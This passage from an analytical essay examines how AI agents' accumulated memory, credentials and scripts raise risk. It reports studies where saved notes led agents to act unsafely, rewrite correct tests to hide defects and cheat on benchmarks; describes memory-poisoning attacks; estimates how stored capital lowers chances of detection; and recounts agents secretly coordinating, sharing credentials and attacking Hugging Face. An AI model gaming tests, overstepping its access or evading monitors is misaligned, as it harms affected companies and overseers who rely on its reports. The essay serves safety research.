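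How much it provides is an empirical question, as Perrier and Bennett largely accept. They call for measuring how consistent agents are before, during and after deployment, but report no measurements of their own. They were also writing in February 2025, and later models may follow stored instructions more reliably.

An agent may be able to seek power even if its sessions don't all act on the same aim. Suppose the store contains a written aim to collect credentials, and each session has a 90% chance of acting on it. The chance that ten sessions in a row will all do so is only 35%, so a plan that required all ten would usually fail. But if each session that follows the aim saves one credential, ten sessions will save nine on average, and a session that ignores the aim doesn't remove the credentials the others saved.

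None of this affects how useful the store is, since a deployment script works for any session that runs it. An agent can also seek resources within a single session, where its working context gives it some continuity.

### What would show seeking

The size of a store cannot show seeking, since all four causes can produce a large one. Better evidence would be an agent that acquires more than its task needs, accepts a cost to the task in order to do so, and does this more when it expects future work that would benefit. The four causes predict different patterns:

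| Cause of growth | Acquires more than the task needs | Accepts a cost to the task | Acquires more when it expects related work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to save | Yes | Only the effort of following the instruction | No, unless the instruction mentions it |
| Retention rule | No effect on what the agent acquires | No | No |
| Trained habit | Yes | Yes, if training rewarded it | Only where the situation resembles training |
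| Plan for an end | Yes | Yes, if the later gain is larger | Yes, including in unfamiliar situations |

A researcher could test for these patterns by giving the agent an option that takes a known number of steps. Suppose the office agent has 20 steps to read a log file and answer a question about it. It already has the access it needs, but it can use 4 of the steps to get a broader token, which would save 3 steps on every later task involving the servers. Getting the token is then worthwhile if the agent expects at least two such tasks. If the researcher makes the token take 10 steps to get, the agent would need to expect at least four such tasks.

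The researcher would tell some agents to expect several server tasks, others to expect the same number of writing tasks, and the rest to expect no more work. An agent that plans ahead should request the token mainly when it expects server tasks, and should need to expect more of them if the token is harder to get. An agent acting from habit would request it about equally often in every group. The researcher could also tell some agents that the harness will erase the store after the session, so nothing they save could help them later.

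Passing this test would not show that an agent is dangerous. Preparing for work that someone has announced is often just good service, and the agent might have no aim beyond doing that work well. It would be more worrying if an agent spent resources to get access when nobody had mentioned any later tasks, and if its choices of what to acquire consistently pointed to one aim that nobody had given it. A negative result would also need careful interpretation, since a weak model might fail to infer that the token would save time.

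Song and colleagues' login study does not meet the standard, since the tasks required the login. Yan and colleagues, like Fei and colleagues, measured how well their systems answered questions from stored notes. Neither team offered a choice between the current task and something useful for later. Wang and colleagues came closer, since their bonus made the reward for one task depend on the next. But they trained and tested the agent on groups of similar tasks, so a learned habit explains its behavior at least as well as a plan does.

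## Harm from stored material when no goal persists

Even if the office agent saves things only because its harness tells it to, and drops every goal when the session ends, its growing store could still make it more dangerous. A mistake can spread further when saved credentials give the agent access to more systems, and a saved note can mislead the agent in a later session if it doesn't fit the new task.

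### How far a mistake can spread

An agent's reach is the set of systems, people and outcomes that it can affect from where it stands. If we count only systems, a simple estimate of the risk is

$$\text{expected harm per task} = \text{error rate} \times \text{systems affected by an error}$$

Suppose the office agent makes one serious error in 1,000 tasks, and each error damages every system the agent can access. With access to two systems, the expected harm is 0.001 × 2 = 0.002 damaged systems per task. If saved tokens give it access to 20 systems, the expected harm rises to 0.02. Over 2,000 tasks, that is an expected 40 damaged systems instead of four, even though the agent's error rate is the same.

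To break even, memory would have to cut the error rate tenfold, to one in 10,000. Stored skills don't seem to help that much. In the SkillsBench comparison by Li and colleagues, skills cut the average failure rate by a factor of about 1.3. Most failures cause no damage, so the rate of harmful errors might fall by more or less than that, but a tenfold drop would be remarkable.

The estimate assumes that every error affects all 20 systems, but a bad command on one website usually damages only that website. Suppose one error in ten spreads to all 20 systems, and the rest stay within the two that the task involves. An average error then affects 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 systems, and memory would only need to cut the error rate by about half. Saved scripts probably raise the share of errors that spread, because the agent runs the same commands everywhere. If the deployment script deletes the wrong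 folder, it may delete it on all four of the company's websites.

The calculation also leaves out increases in the error rate caused by memory, which several experiments suggest can be large.

### Notes broader than the occasion

A user who tells an agent not to ask before deleting a scratch file has not agreed to let it make payments without asking. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when an agent applies the file instruction to payments anyway. The experiments involve no attacker, and the agents write their own memory notes.

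The account depends on a memory's scope, meaning the situations it applies to. Let $H$ be the original interaction and $m$ the memory that the agent keeps from it. Then $\mathrm{sc}(H)$ is the set of situations in which the lesson of $H$ is warranted, $\mathrm{sc}(m)$ is the set that the memory covers as worded, and $\mathrm{sc}_\pi(m)$ is the set in which the agent $\pi$ actually acts on it. The agent goes wrong in a situation $x$ when

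$$x \in \mathrm{sc}_\pi(m) \setminus \mathrm{sc}(H)$$

In words, the agent acts on the memory where the lesson isn't warranted. If $x$ is in $\mathrm{sc}(m)$, the agent has followed a note that was too broad. If $x$ is outside it, the note was worded narrowly enough, but the agent read it too broadly. A raw transcript has the same scope as the interaction it records, so any such error it causes must come from how the agent reads it.

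For example, the office agent might learn that it can delete files in a scratch folder without asking. It could save "in the scratch folder, delete without asking" or just "delete without asking". If it follows its notes exactly, the full version never causes an error, but the short version causes one on every deletion elsewhere that needed a check. If 95% of deletions are of that kind, the short version raises the error rate from zero to 95%, although the remembered action is still correct in the scratch folder.

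To test this, Liang and colleagues gave agents 20 low-stakes coding chores, such as deleting a to-do file or revoking an unused development token. When the agent asked for confirmation, a scripted user replied with some variant of "you don't need to keep asking me." The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note.

The researchers put that note into a fresh session with one of 300 simulated high-stakes scenarios. In 200 of them, looking around would reveal a reason to ask the user before acting. In the other 100, no user was available, but an optional check would expose the problem. A judging model rated the stakes at a median of 2 out of 10 for the chores and 9 for the scenarios. The agent's instructions also called for care with irreversible actions.

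Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in under 1% of runs. With their own notes, the rates were 66% to 81% for Sonnet 4.6 and 35% to 58% for Opus 4.7, depending on scenario type. In one scenario, a user asked the agent to apply the month-end payment settings, which would send about $1.2 million to an unfamiliar account. Without memory, Sonnet 4.6 questioned the account in all ten runs. When it had a note from a session in which it had deleted some benchmark results, it applied the settings in all ten runs without comment.

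The chores all involved coding, but the notes were about as harmful in everyday scenarios, such as cancelling a care visit. The table gives the percentage of unsafe runs in the everyday scenarios where the agent should have asked the user.

| Model | No memory | Raw transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4 | 33.7 | 79.0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.6 | 22.6 | 57.6 |
| Sonnet 5 | 10.9 | 13.7 | 39.1 |
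| Opus 4.8 | 1.3 | 17.0 | 16.1 |
| Fable 5 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 4.8 |

The newer Sonnet and Opus models did better with notes than their predecessors, and Fable 5, the strongest of the five models, did best. The transcripts also caused harm, so better note-taking alone would not solve the problem.

Reading the notes and deleting the sweeping ones would not prevent the harm either. Liang and colleagues had a model rate 599 notes, and 93% were broader than the user's instruction, by an average of about two levels on a five-level scale. But a note's wording predicted behavior poorly. Notes rated in the three narrower levels still led to unsafe actions 79.1% of the time, compared with 86.0% for the broadest. GPT-5.6, the only model tested from outside the Claude family, wrote a standing rule in only 15% of its permission notes, yet it also acted unsafely more often with the notes than without them.

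In a variation, the user said "you should prioritize speed here" instead of waiving confirmation. Only 32 of 575 notes limited this to the task at hand, and a judging model classified most of the rest as standing goals. With these notes, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in 51% to 72% of runs. This variation doesn't quite fit the case of an agent without lasting goals, because the agents left out the word "here" and so turned a request about one task into a modest goal that persists across sessions.

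Notes also distorted the agents' judgment of other people's work. After a user had asked for kindness following a painful event, agents were more likely to miss errors in that user's mathematics or prefer the user's weaker poem. After a user had complained about lenient feedback, agents found faults that weren't there. Opus 4.7 claimed flaws in 60.5% of sound arguments, up from about 1%, and Fable 5 in 53.9%. Fable 5 resisted permission notes, but it evidently doesn't resist every kind of note.

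### Procedures repeated in the wrong place

A procedure can be right for one task and harmful on another that looks the same. Liang and colleagues gave agents ten coding sessions in which the code was correct but a test was out of date, so the proper repair was to update the test. They then tested the reverse in 50 cases, where a safeguard was broken and a correct test caught it. In one, a permission check gave an unknown role administrator rights. The agent could not edit the code, so it should have left the test failing and reported the problem.

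When agents had their notes, they often changed the test so that it passed, which hid the defect from anyone relying on the test. Sonnet 5 did this in 82.3% of runs, compared with 3.2% without memory, and Opus 4.7 in 76.8%, compared with 12.0%. Fable 5 did so in 5.3% of runs with memory and never without it. Raw transcripts of the same sessions increased the behavior only in Sonnet 4.6, so most of the harm here came from turning the experience into a rule. In one example, Opus 4.7 noticed the bug but still rewrote the correct test.

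The notes also increased cheating on ImpossibleBench, software tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by breaking the rules. Without memory, four of the five Claude models cheated in 28% to 30% of runs. Notes from the test repairs raised the cheating rate by 4 percentage points for Sonnet 4.6, 16 for Sonnet 5 and 19 for Opus 4.7. The rate for Opus 4.8, which had been fairly resistant to permission notes, rose from 29% to 74%.

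Fable 5's rate barely changed, from 18% to 19%, but those figures count runs that reached the message limit as honest. Among runs that finished, the rate rose from 22% to 34%.

The agents in those experiments learned a procedure that was correct at the time, but an agent can also save one that was unsafe from the start. In an example from Mao and colleagues, a user asks a coding agent to write a Git hook (a script that runs automatically when someone uses the version-control system) that sends local settings files to a team address, and to save the hook as the standard. Many tasks later, someone asks only for the standard hooks, and the agent writes one that sends private settings to an outside address.

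Mao and colleagues built a benchmark of 525 tasks to measure how often this happens. It has 25 sequences, each with nine malicious tasks and nine related harmless ones in alternating blocks of three, followed by three harmless tasks in a new session. Only the skill library carries over from one task to the next. The agent can do harm in the final session only if it saved an unsafe procedure earlier, then retrieves it and follows it. The researchers call these steps gates and recorded each one separately.

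The tests covered 21 combinations of agent and skill-saving method. All 21 saved unsafe skills, 19 retrieved at least one in the new session, and 15 caused harm there (14 with a second judging model). EvoSkill led to harm in 25.3% to 30.7% of the final tasks, depending on the agent, while SkillOpt led to harm in none. With the OpenClaw agent, SkillOpt wrote very general unsafe skills, but the agent never retrieved them.

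In 12 of the 15 harmful combinations, the agent also completed more of the final tasks than the same agent did without saved skills. An operator who judged the agent by the tasks it completed would have had little reason to look at the library.

Tools that an agent writes for itself can cause similar trouble. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave agents pairs of tasks in which a tool from the first would be risky in the second. For example, an agent might write a tool that unpacks archives, then receive an archive built to write files outside the folder it is unpacked into. Across eight models and 25 pairs, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. Each pair targeted a known type of vulnerability, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary tools.

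### Shortcuts that earned good ratings

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from past successes. Shao and colleagues gave seven models memories of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, including the feedback on each response. They wrote these histories so that a simple response tended to earn good ratings. On a new case where that response was wrong, the models gave an unsafe answer 71.8% of the time on average, and never did so without the memories. In the medical setting, one agent offered reassurance and breathing exercises to a user who had been shot.

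In a longer simulation, a customer-service agent built up its own history over 100 rounds. It behaved safely for dozens of rounds, until it granted a single unreasonable refund and got a high rating. By round 60, it had come to associate refunds with good ratings and behaved much less safely.

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test of prepared histories on 11 newer models. Their team overlaps with the original one, so this is not an independent replication. With the histories, ten of the 11 were unsafe in 90% to 100% of customer-service cases, compared with at most 10% without them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was never unsafe in any field.

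The sales results are much less convincing. The same ten models were already unsafe in 40% to 80% of sales cases without any memory, so the histories account for only part of their high rates. The test also had only 40 cases across the four fields, so a difference of ten percentage points may come from a single case.

In a third experiment by Shao and colleagues, which used no misleading ratings, an agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing ordinary software bugs and saving strategies. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before the rounds and 54.4% with the saved strategies in its context. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. About a quarter of requests made with the strategies in context got neither a refusal nor a harmful result. This kind of harm still requires a user to ask for something harmful, but the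 user didn't have to tamper with the store.

Telling agents to treat memories as references instead of rules helped somewhat. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, it raised the refusal rate to 66.9% and lowered the average unsafe rate with rated histories to 51.4%. Liu and colleagues got erratic results from a similar prompt. GPT-5.2's unsafe rate fell from 100% to zero in sales but stayed at 100% in customer service, and two other models got worse in sales.

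Liang and colleagues did not test a remedy. They suggest storing each memory with its scope, and asking the user before a remembered preference permits an irreversible action. (A remedy that Mao and colleagues did test, which screens skills at saving and retrieval, cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%.)

### Does more memory mean more harm?

Most of these experiments compare an agent that has memory with one that has none. Counting an agent's mistakes over several months can be a misleading way to test whether harm grows with the amount of stored material, as Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Remembering More, Risking More*. They had an assistant work through 1,867 emails from one mailbox at Enron, the energy company, in the period before its collapse. Violations increased over time, but they also increased for an assistant with no memory, because the emails had become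 more numerous and more sensitive.

They therefore saved copies of the memory at different points and tested the same requests against each copy, without letting the tests add to it. For office assistants, they attributed a violation to memory only if the response with memory was unsafe, the same model's response without memory was safe, and the unsafe content could be traced to something retrieved. In a typical case, an assistant at a medical practice copies notes on one diabetic patient's treatment into a reply to another.

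The researchers tested eight memory designs for office assistants. They also tested agents like OpenClaw, which work directly on a user's computer and keep their memory in plain files. For these, they planted unique strings in place of real credentials and checked whether the strings appeared in the agent's answers, files or logs.

In both kinds of agent, the rate of violations caused by memory tended to rise as memory accumulated. Shuffling the earlier interactions made little difference, so their content seems to matter more than their order. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that in the computer-using agents, safety instructions have less effect among many routine notes, and that frequent mentions of settings and services make handling credentials look normal.

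The upward trend is more reliable than the rates. Many of the test requests came from a set that had already caused a violation in a pilot run. A random set showed the same trend at lower rates, and the researchers warn against using either set's rates to estimate how often violations happen in real use.

In other experiments, harm rose less steadily with the number of earlier tasks or sessions. When Mao and colleagues varied the number of malicious tasks for two of their combinations, the first three tasks raised harm in the new session from 16.0% to 35.3%, and six more raised it only to 41.3%. In Liang and colleagues' broken-safeguard cases, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 hid more than half of the defects after a single test-repair session. Opus 4.8 hid 41.2% after ten sessions but only 17.8% after 15, though each figure depends on six sets of notes.

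Unrelated material in memory can reduce the harm. When Sonnet 4.6's memory file already contained about 2,300 characters on a user's hobbies and other harmless matters, its unsafe rate with permission notes fell from 80.1% to 52.8%. The model wrote fewer general rules, but those it wrote were as harmful as before.

These results suggest that a larger store is riskier partly because it has had more chances to pick up a bad item. If each session had a 1% chance of saving a note as harmful as the ones above, the store would have a 63% chance of containing at least one after 100 sessions.

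### How well the evidence holds up

A store has no effect until someone starts a session that reads it and acts on it. Until then, people can inspect the store or delete it. Two of Mao and colleagues' 21 combinations never retrieved an unsafe skill in the new session, and another four retrieved one without causing harm. On this view, the harm comes from the retrieval system and the model rather than the store.

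Stored notes do nothing until a session reads them, but that is little reassurance to a company that uses its agent every day. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, the harness loaded the notes automatically, so every session read them. Someone who steals a token can use it without any agent session. The company can still remove the risk from a bad note by keeping later sessions from reading it, which would be much harder if the lesson were in the model's weights.

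A second objection is that these are errors of competence, since none of the agents was trying to gain access or escape control, and that better models should make fewer of them. The experiments provide no evidence of power-seeking, but a payment to the wrong account loses the same amount of money whatever the agent's reasons.

A lack of competence also seems a poor explanation for these failures, since Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 handled the same scenarios safely more than 99% of the time without notes. Fable 5's low rates of unsafe behavior support the hope that better models will be safer, but it still acted unsafely almost four times as often with permission notes as without them, and Opus 4.8 became the model that cheated most.

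All the experiments also took place in test environments, often with a trap in every scenario, while real tasks are mostly uneventful. Suppose one task in 1,000 contains a hidden problem like those in the high-stakes scenarios. Over a million tasks, an agent that misses 1% of these problems would take ten unsafe actions, and one that misses 80% because of a note would take 800. If the agent with the note could also access 20 systems instead of two, and each unsafe action affected all of them, the number of damaged systems would rise from 20 to 16,000.

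The absolute numbers depend on a guess about how often problems arise, but the eightyfold increase in unsafe actions does not. The increase depends on the note being in the store and on the agent reading it during the session. Users may seldom tell an agent to stop asking, and a harness that searches a large store might not return the note.

A bigger problem for Mao and colleagues' results is that half of the tasks the agents learned from were attacks, and the researchers chose types of attack that had already produced an unsafe skill or a harmful result in trials. When they replaced the attacks with harmless tasks, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. All 21 combinations also ran on one model, MiniMax-M2.7. The benchmark is good evidence that an unsafe procedure can outlast the session that produced it, but little evidence that ordinary work produces one.

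The case for harm from ordinary work therefore rests mainly on the studies by Liang and colleagues and by Al-Tawaha and colleagues, which used harmless interactions. The best-supported result is that a note from a harmless chore can make the same model far more likely to act unsafely on the same task. The size of that effect varies too much between models for Sonnet 4.6's rates to represent agents in general. The evidence also supports the direction of the upward trend with more memory, but not its size. The reach calculation holds wherever errors can spread, regardless of what the notes contain.

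Memory can carry warnings as well as bad habits. Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where some of them rewrote the file that holds their core instructions. They then gave one rewritten file to four models and tested them with 30 attacks that hid instructions in web pages. The total number of successful attacks across the four models fell from 35 to 24. Safety was an unusually common topic on the forum, the subject of 34 of its 100 most popular posts, so agents that read worse advice might have written a worse file.

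Agents can also apply a saved warning too broadly, as they can any other note. The users who complained about lenient feedback were in effect warning agents against it, and their complaints led the agents to reject sound work.

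## How a later goal can use what earlier tasks stored

Suppose an outsider persuades the office agent to copy the company's customer records to another server. The agent's forty earlier tasks were unrelated to this, but while doing them it stored a token, a map showing which database holds the records, and a script that moves files onto servers. An agent with an empty store would have to get all three first, which would take time, cost money and give people more chances to notice.

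### Twenty steps or eight

Let the plan need 20 preparatory steps, such as finding the right database, getting access to it and testing a transfer. At each step there is a 5% chance, independent of the other steps, that someone notices and asks what the agent is doing. The chance that this happens at least once is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$$

If ordinary tasks have already done 12 of the steps, eight remain, and the chance falls to $1 - 0.95^{8} = 0.34$.

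People may well have watched the other 12 steps too, but they would have seen only an agent getting a token to publish a page someone had asked for, so they would have had no reason to step in.

The store also saves time. At half an hour per step, the preparation takes ten hours from scratch and four with the store. If the harness limits sessions to six hours, only the agent with the store can finish in one session. Finishing in one session may matter more than the cost, because an aim that comes up in one session may be gone by the next.

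The calculation depends heavily on the steps being independent. If a single monitoring program watches all of them, it may detect this kind of activity every time or not at all. In the extreme case, it has a 5% chance of catching the plan whether 20 steps remain or eight, so the store does not change the chance of detection.

Some steps are also much more likely to be noticed than others. Suppose two of the 20 steps involve getting access and each has a 30% chance of being noticed, while the other 18 are routine and each has a 2% chance.

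| Steps the store replaces | Steps left | Chance of notice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 access, 18 routine | 66% |
| 12 routine | 2 access, 6 routine | 57% |
| 2 access, 10 routine | 8 routine | 15% |

The last two rows both save 12 steps, but having the credential already stored avoids far more risk than having the script. Getting a credential is probably conspicuous, since it usually involves another person or a system that logs requests. The agent works out a script mostly in its own context, where the server's administrator would never see it.

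### A new instruction or a new model

The most common source of a later goal is the next instruction. Most instructions are harmless, and the company keeps a memory store so that the agent can help with them. Problems arise when the person giving the instruction has less access than the agent. An intern who can't open the payroll system might ask an agent that can, and the payroll system would receive only the agent's valid token. The agent would have to check the intern's rights as well as its own. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied were poor at telling an owner's authority from a stranger's.

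An agent can also be running on a new model by the time it receives a later goal. When a company upgrades its agent, it will usually want to keep the store, and the exchange of stores in the bank experiment suggests that the new model could use it. But the administrator who approved the token was judging the old agent, as was anyone who tested its safety. A stronger model may also find uses for stored items that its predecessor couldn't use.

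Something like this happened at OpenAI in 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), earlier agents' activity had left behind signing-key material, which is secret data that a system uses to vouch for new credentials. During a separate test run, another internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, found the material and used it to create a new administrator credential. Nobody had designed this material as a memory store, and Axios doesn't report whether the model was newer than the agents that left it. Signing-key material is more useful than an ordinary token, which expires, because whoever holds the key may be able to keep making new tokens until someone replaces it.

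### Pooled findings in the Hugging Face incident

Other agents can supply a goal as well as the means to pursue it. The best-documented case is from July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI meant the agents to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

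The most detailed account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. They found that the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July.

The message board was an improvised shared store that OpenAI had neither designed nor approved. It worked much like a memory store, because an agent's findings stayed on the board after its run ended. Some agents also seem to have backed up their notes there, since occasional resets returned their working environments to an earlier state.

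The clearest case of an agent inheriting another's work came about ten hours after the board began. A new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget, and asked for the founder's notes. The founder replied with a file of findings and unfinished projects. The new agent learned from the file that the founder had already inspected a piece of source code, so it didn't need to. It went on to coordinate hundreds of agents, and METR estimates that it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active.

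Access spread the same way. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board, so every other agent there could use them without searching. When the attack began in earnest the next day, over 90% of the 533 agents METR counted as active on the board at the time joined in.

A made-up example shows why pooling helps so much. Suppose each idea an agent tries has a 1 in 500 chance of working. An agent that tries 50 ideas alone has about a 10% chance of finding one that works. If 1,200 agents try one idea each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 91%, and if that agent posts the result, all the others have it too.

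METR concluded that the agents reached several milestones that a lone agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long run. Some experiments were impossible for a lone agent because the result arrived only after its run had ended, when only other agents could read it. Agents also volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing. But the investigators admit that they can't easily tell how difficult some of the milestones were, or how much of the coordination was a distraction.

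The agents never found the general way to pass that they were looking for, at least in the period under investigation. Part of the reason was a mistake they had in common, and a shared store can spread errors as easily as discoveries. Many believed that the benchmark would apply a certain check, which OpenAI had not implemented, and they put enormous effort into getting around it.

The assigned tasks gave every agent the same aim, which was to pass the benchmark. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way, so agents with impossible tasks had the same reason to cheat. METR used a model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about how the benchmark scored them, 25 were following another agent's assignment or dividing up work, and 21 wanted to help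 their peers. The categories overlap, and the investigators did not check the classifications in detail.

The board still added to the assigned aim, because no agent's task included attacking Hugging Face. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI listed "agents adopting goals from one another" among the main causes. One researcher told METR that developers had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted assignments from strangers so readily.

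Some agents objected on ethical grounds, but Engadget reports that others carried on in their place. This is a serious weakness of any shared store. If 20 agents read the same finding and each has an independent 90% chance of refusing to misuse it, the chance that all of them refuse is about 12%.

Other agents share findings with permission. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) points out that Hugging Face itself hosts spaces where people can add their agents to a shared message board. Sharing findings this way would presumably help agents with legitimate work.

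METR's counts of agents and messages are more reliable than its account of the agents' motives. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. The agents reading the transcripts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms of the inquiry and limited its scope. It also reports that METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, found the AI analysis "very credulous" about the reasoning of the agents under investigation.

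### Outsiders who steal or alter the store

An outsider who steals the office agent's store gets everything in it that can be copied, including the token, the script and the map, and can then use these for any goal without the agent. The agent's standing with colleagues and the approvals saved in its harness are much harder to steal, because they work only for the agent.

To exploit those, an outsider would have to change what the agent does. One way is memory poisoning, which plants false information or malicious instructions in an agent's memory to affect a later session. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* gives an example from the security company Forcepoint. An assistant reads a web page with hidden text that names a fake company as the official emergency travel agency, and saves this as a fact. When the user's flight is cancelled a month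 later, the assistant recommends the fake company.

The best-known attack of this kind is MINJA, short for Memory Injection Attack, which Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. The attacker can only send requests and read the answers, as any user can. These requests lead the agent to write misleading records into its memory. In a medical example, the records would make the agent answer questions about one patient with another patient's data. Across agents for online shopping, medical records and general questions, the attack got its records into memory 98.2% of the time on average, and later steered the agent's reasoning as intended 76.8% of the time.

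The attack relies on all users sharing one memory and on the agent retrieving past records that resemble the current request. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, suspected that the published rates also depended on idealised conditions, especially a memory with few legitimate records. They repeated the medical attack with an empty memory and with one that already held six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted patient.

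| Model | Attack success, empty memory | Attack success, six legitimate records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 6.67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.94% | 0% |

The legitimate records seem to have helped in two ways. With GPT-4o-mini, they crowded out the bad records, and the rate of successful injection fell from 100% to about 27%. With Llama, nearly all the injections still succeeded, but the model followed the pattern of the correct examples rather than the injected ones.

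A fuller store was therefore safer in this experiment. But the study was small, with one pair of patients, 50 wordings of the attack and two fairly weak models, and the agent judged similarity by comparing spelling. An attacker could also choose a subject on which the store has no good records. The office agent has published many pages but may have dealt with only one supplier's bank details, so a false record about those would compete with few good ones.

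*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents without defences, and poisoned memories shifted between 55% and 67% of their responses towards the attacker's target. Entries that arrived through other agents or tool results did more damage than those from users. However, *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises an earlier attack for working only if the agent stores the same text hundreds of times, which simple removal of duplicates would prevent.

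*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving a lot helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities. This makes it hard to build up instrumental capital safely. If the office agent had saved nothing without a person's approval, it would have been harder to poison, but it might never have built its map.

### Beliefs that change what a value covers

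The goal could also come from the store itself. Seth Herd (2025) argues in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* that agents with memory will form new beliefs, some of which will change how their values apply. "Alignment" in the title means how well an AI system's aims match those its developers intended.

Herd starts from the usual argument for memory, that it saves an agent from working out the same thing again. The agent will therefore store its conclusions. Most will only help it pursue its existing goals, but a few may concern the concepts used to express its values. In Herd's example, an agent that values being helpful, harmless and honest towards people concludes that "people" includes some animals or AI systems, and stores that belief. This greatly changes how its values apply, even though their wording stays the same.

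In a more ordinary case, an office agent might have a firm rule against sending customer data outside the company and save a note that a contractor "is part of the company". In a later session, it could send the contractor the whole customer database and treat this as consistent with the rule. The note would have changed what the agent's existing goal allowed, without anyone giving it a new one.

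Herd thinks an agent that reflected on its beliefs and values might make them more consistent, but he finds it hard to predict whether the result would be better or worse. He calls the early evidence noisy, and he had not looked closely at the reports he mentions, such as those of chatbots that claimed to be self-aware and wanted to survive. At the time, he also knew of no agent that directed its own long-term memory.

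That last condition has changed, because the agents tested by Liang and colleagues wrote their own notes and sometimes turned a passing request into a standing goal. The experiments support the idea that a stored note can change what an agent treats as permitted, but they don't show an agent revising a concept as basic as "people" through its own reflection.

One objection is that the new belief may be true and the change may be an improvement. If the office agent learns that a "test" database contains real customers' details, it should start applying its privacy rule to that database. A developer who prevented every belief from changing how the agent applies its values would also block this improvement. Herd largely accepts this objection because he doubts that anyone can neatly separate the learning that shifts alignment from the learning that makes an agent useful.

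Another objection is that a stored sentence may have little effect on a model whose weights haven't changed. The model may ignore it, as Perrier and Bennett emphasise, or the search may not return it. One commenter on Herd's essay observed that ChatGPT's memory of past chats behaved like a search tool, which either found something or didn't, and had made little difference overall. However, the comment dates from 2025 and concerns a chatbot rather than an agent that writes its own notes and acts on them.

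People can also delete a stored belief, but only if they recognise that it matters. A belief such as "The contractor is part of the company" looks like an ordinary fact, and in some contexts it might be correct.

This has the least evidence of all the possible sources of a later goal. Studying it would take fairly few resources. Herd suggests giving agents a simple memory and letting them form beliefs in text-based virtual environments, where they wouldn't need to be very competent.

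### What reduces the savings

The fall from 64% to 34% depends on three assumptions, any of which can be wrong: that all 12 stored items still work, that the agent finds them, and that replacing them would have been risky.

Credentials expire, contacts leave and systems change. If each stored item has a 70% chance of still working, and the agent has to redo the step when it doesn't, the agent's chance of being noticed is 45% instead of 34%. Trying an item that no longer works can also attract attention, since a server may log a failed login. If each failed attempt is as likely to be noticed as an ordinary step, the chance rises to 54%. In that case, if fewer than about half the items still work, an agent that tries them all is more likely to be noticed than one that starts from scratch.

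Agents can lose access quickly, as the Hugging Face incident shows. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. Some noticed that their keys no longer worked, and one posted a message to tell the others. The notes and code on the board were still there, but the credentials were useless.

An agent may also fail to find what it has stored. If its harness returns only records that resemble the current task, a request to copy customer data might not bring up a script saved under "publish website". Suppose the search returns only three of the 12 useful items. The agent must then do 17 steps itself, and the chance that someone notices is 58%, only slightly lower than with no store. This problem affects lessons and scripts most, because the agent usually finds them by their descriptions. It affects credentials less, because a harness often loads them from a configuration file whatever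 the task. An agent with a definite goal can also search its files deliberately, much as new arrivals on the message board browsed the messages others had left.

The last assumption is weakest for skills, because a good enough model can often work out a procedure again with little effort and without anyone noticing. The message board is an example. OpenAI cleared an earlier board by 6 July, but Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that two days later agents had created another by a completely different mechanism. The agent that founded the main board didn't know that others had started one about five hours earlier. Researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to improvise such boards since at least May. The know-how may therefore have been in the models' weights, and clearing a store would not remove it from there.

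The table gives a rough judgement of how much each problem reduces the value of stored items to a later goal.

| Kind of capital | Expiry and change | Search limited to similar tasks | Cheap to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | Some: scripts fail when systems change | A lot | A lot, and more with better models |
| Knowledge of systems | Some, often with no error message | Some | Little, if the agent has to look or ask |
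| Credentials | A lot, unless they can produce new ones | Little | Little |
| Contacts and standing | Some | Some for addresses, little for standing | Little, since trust takes time |

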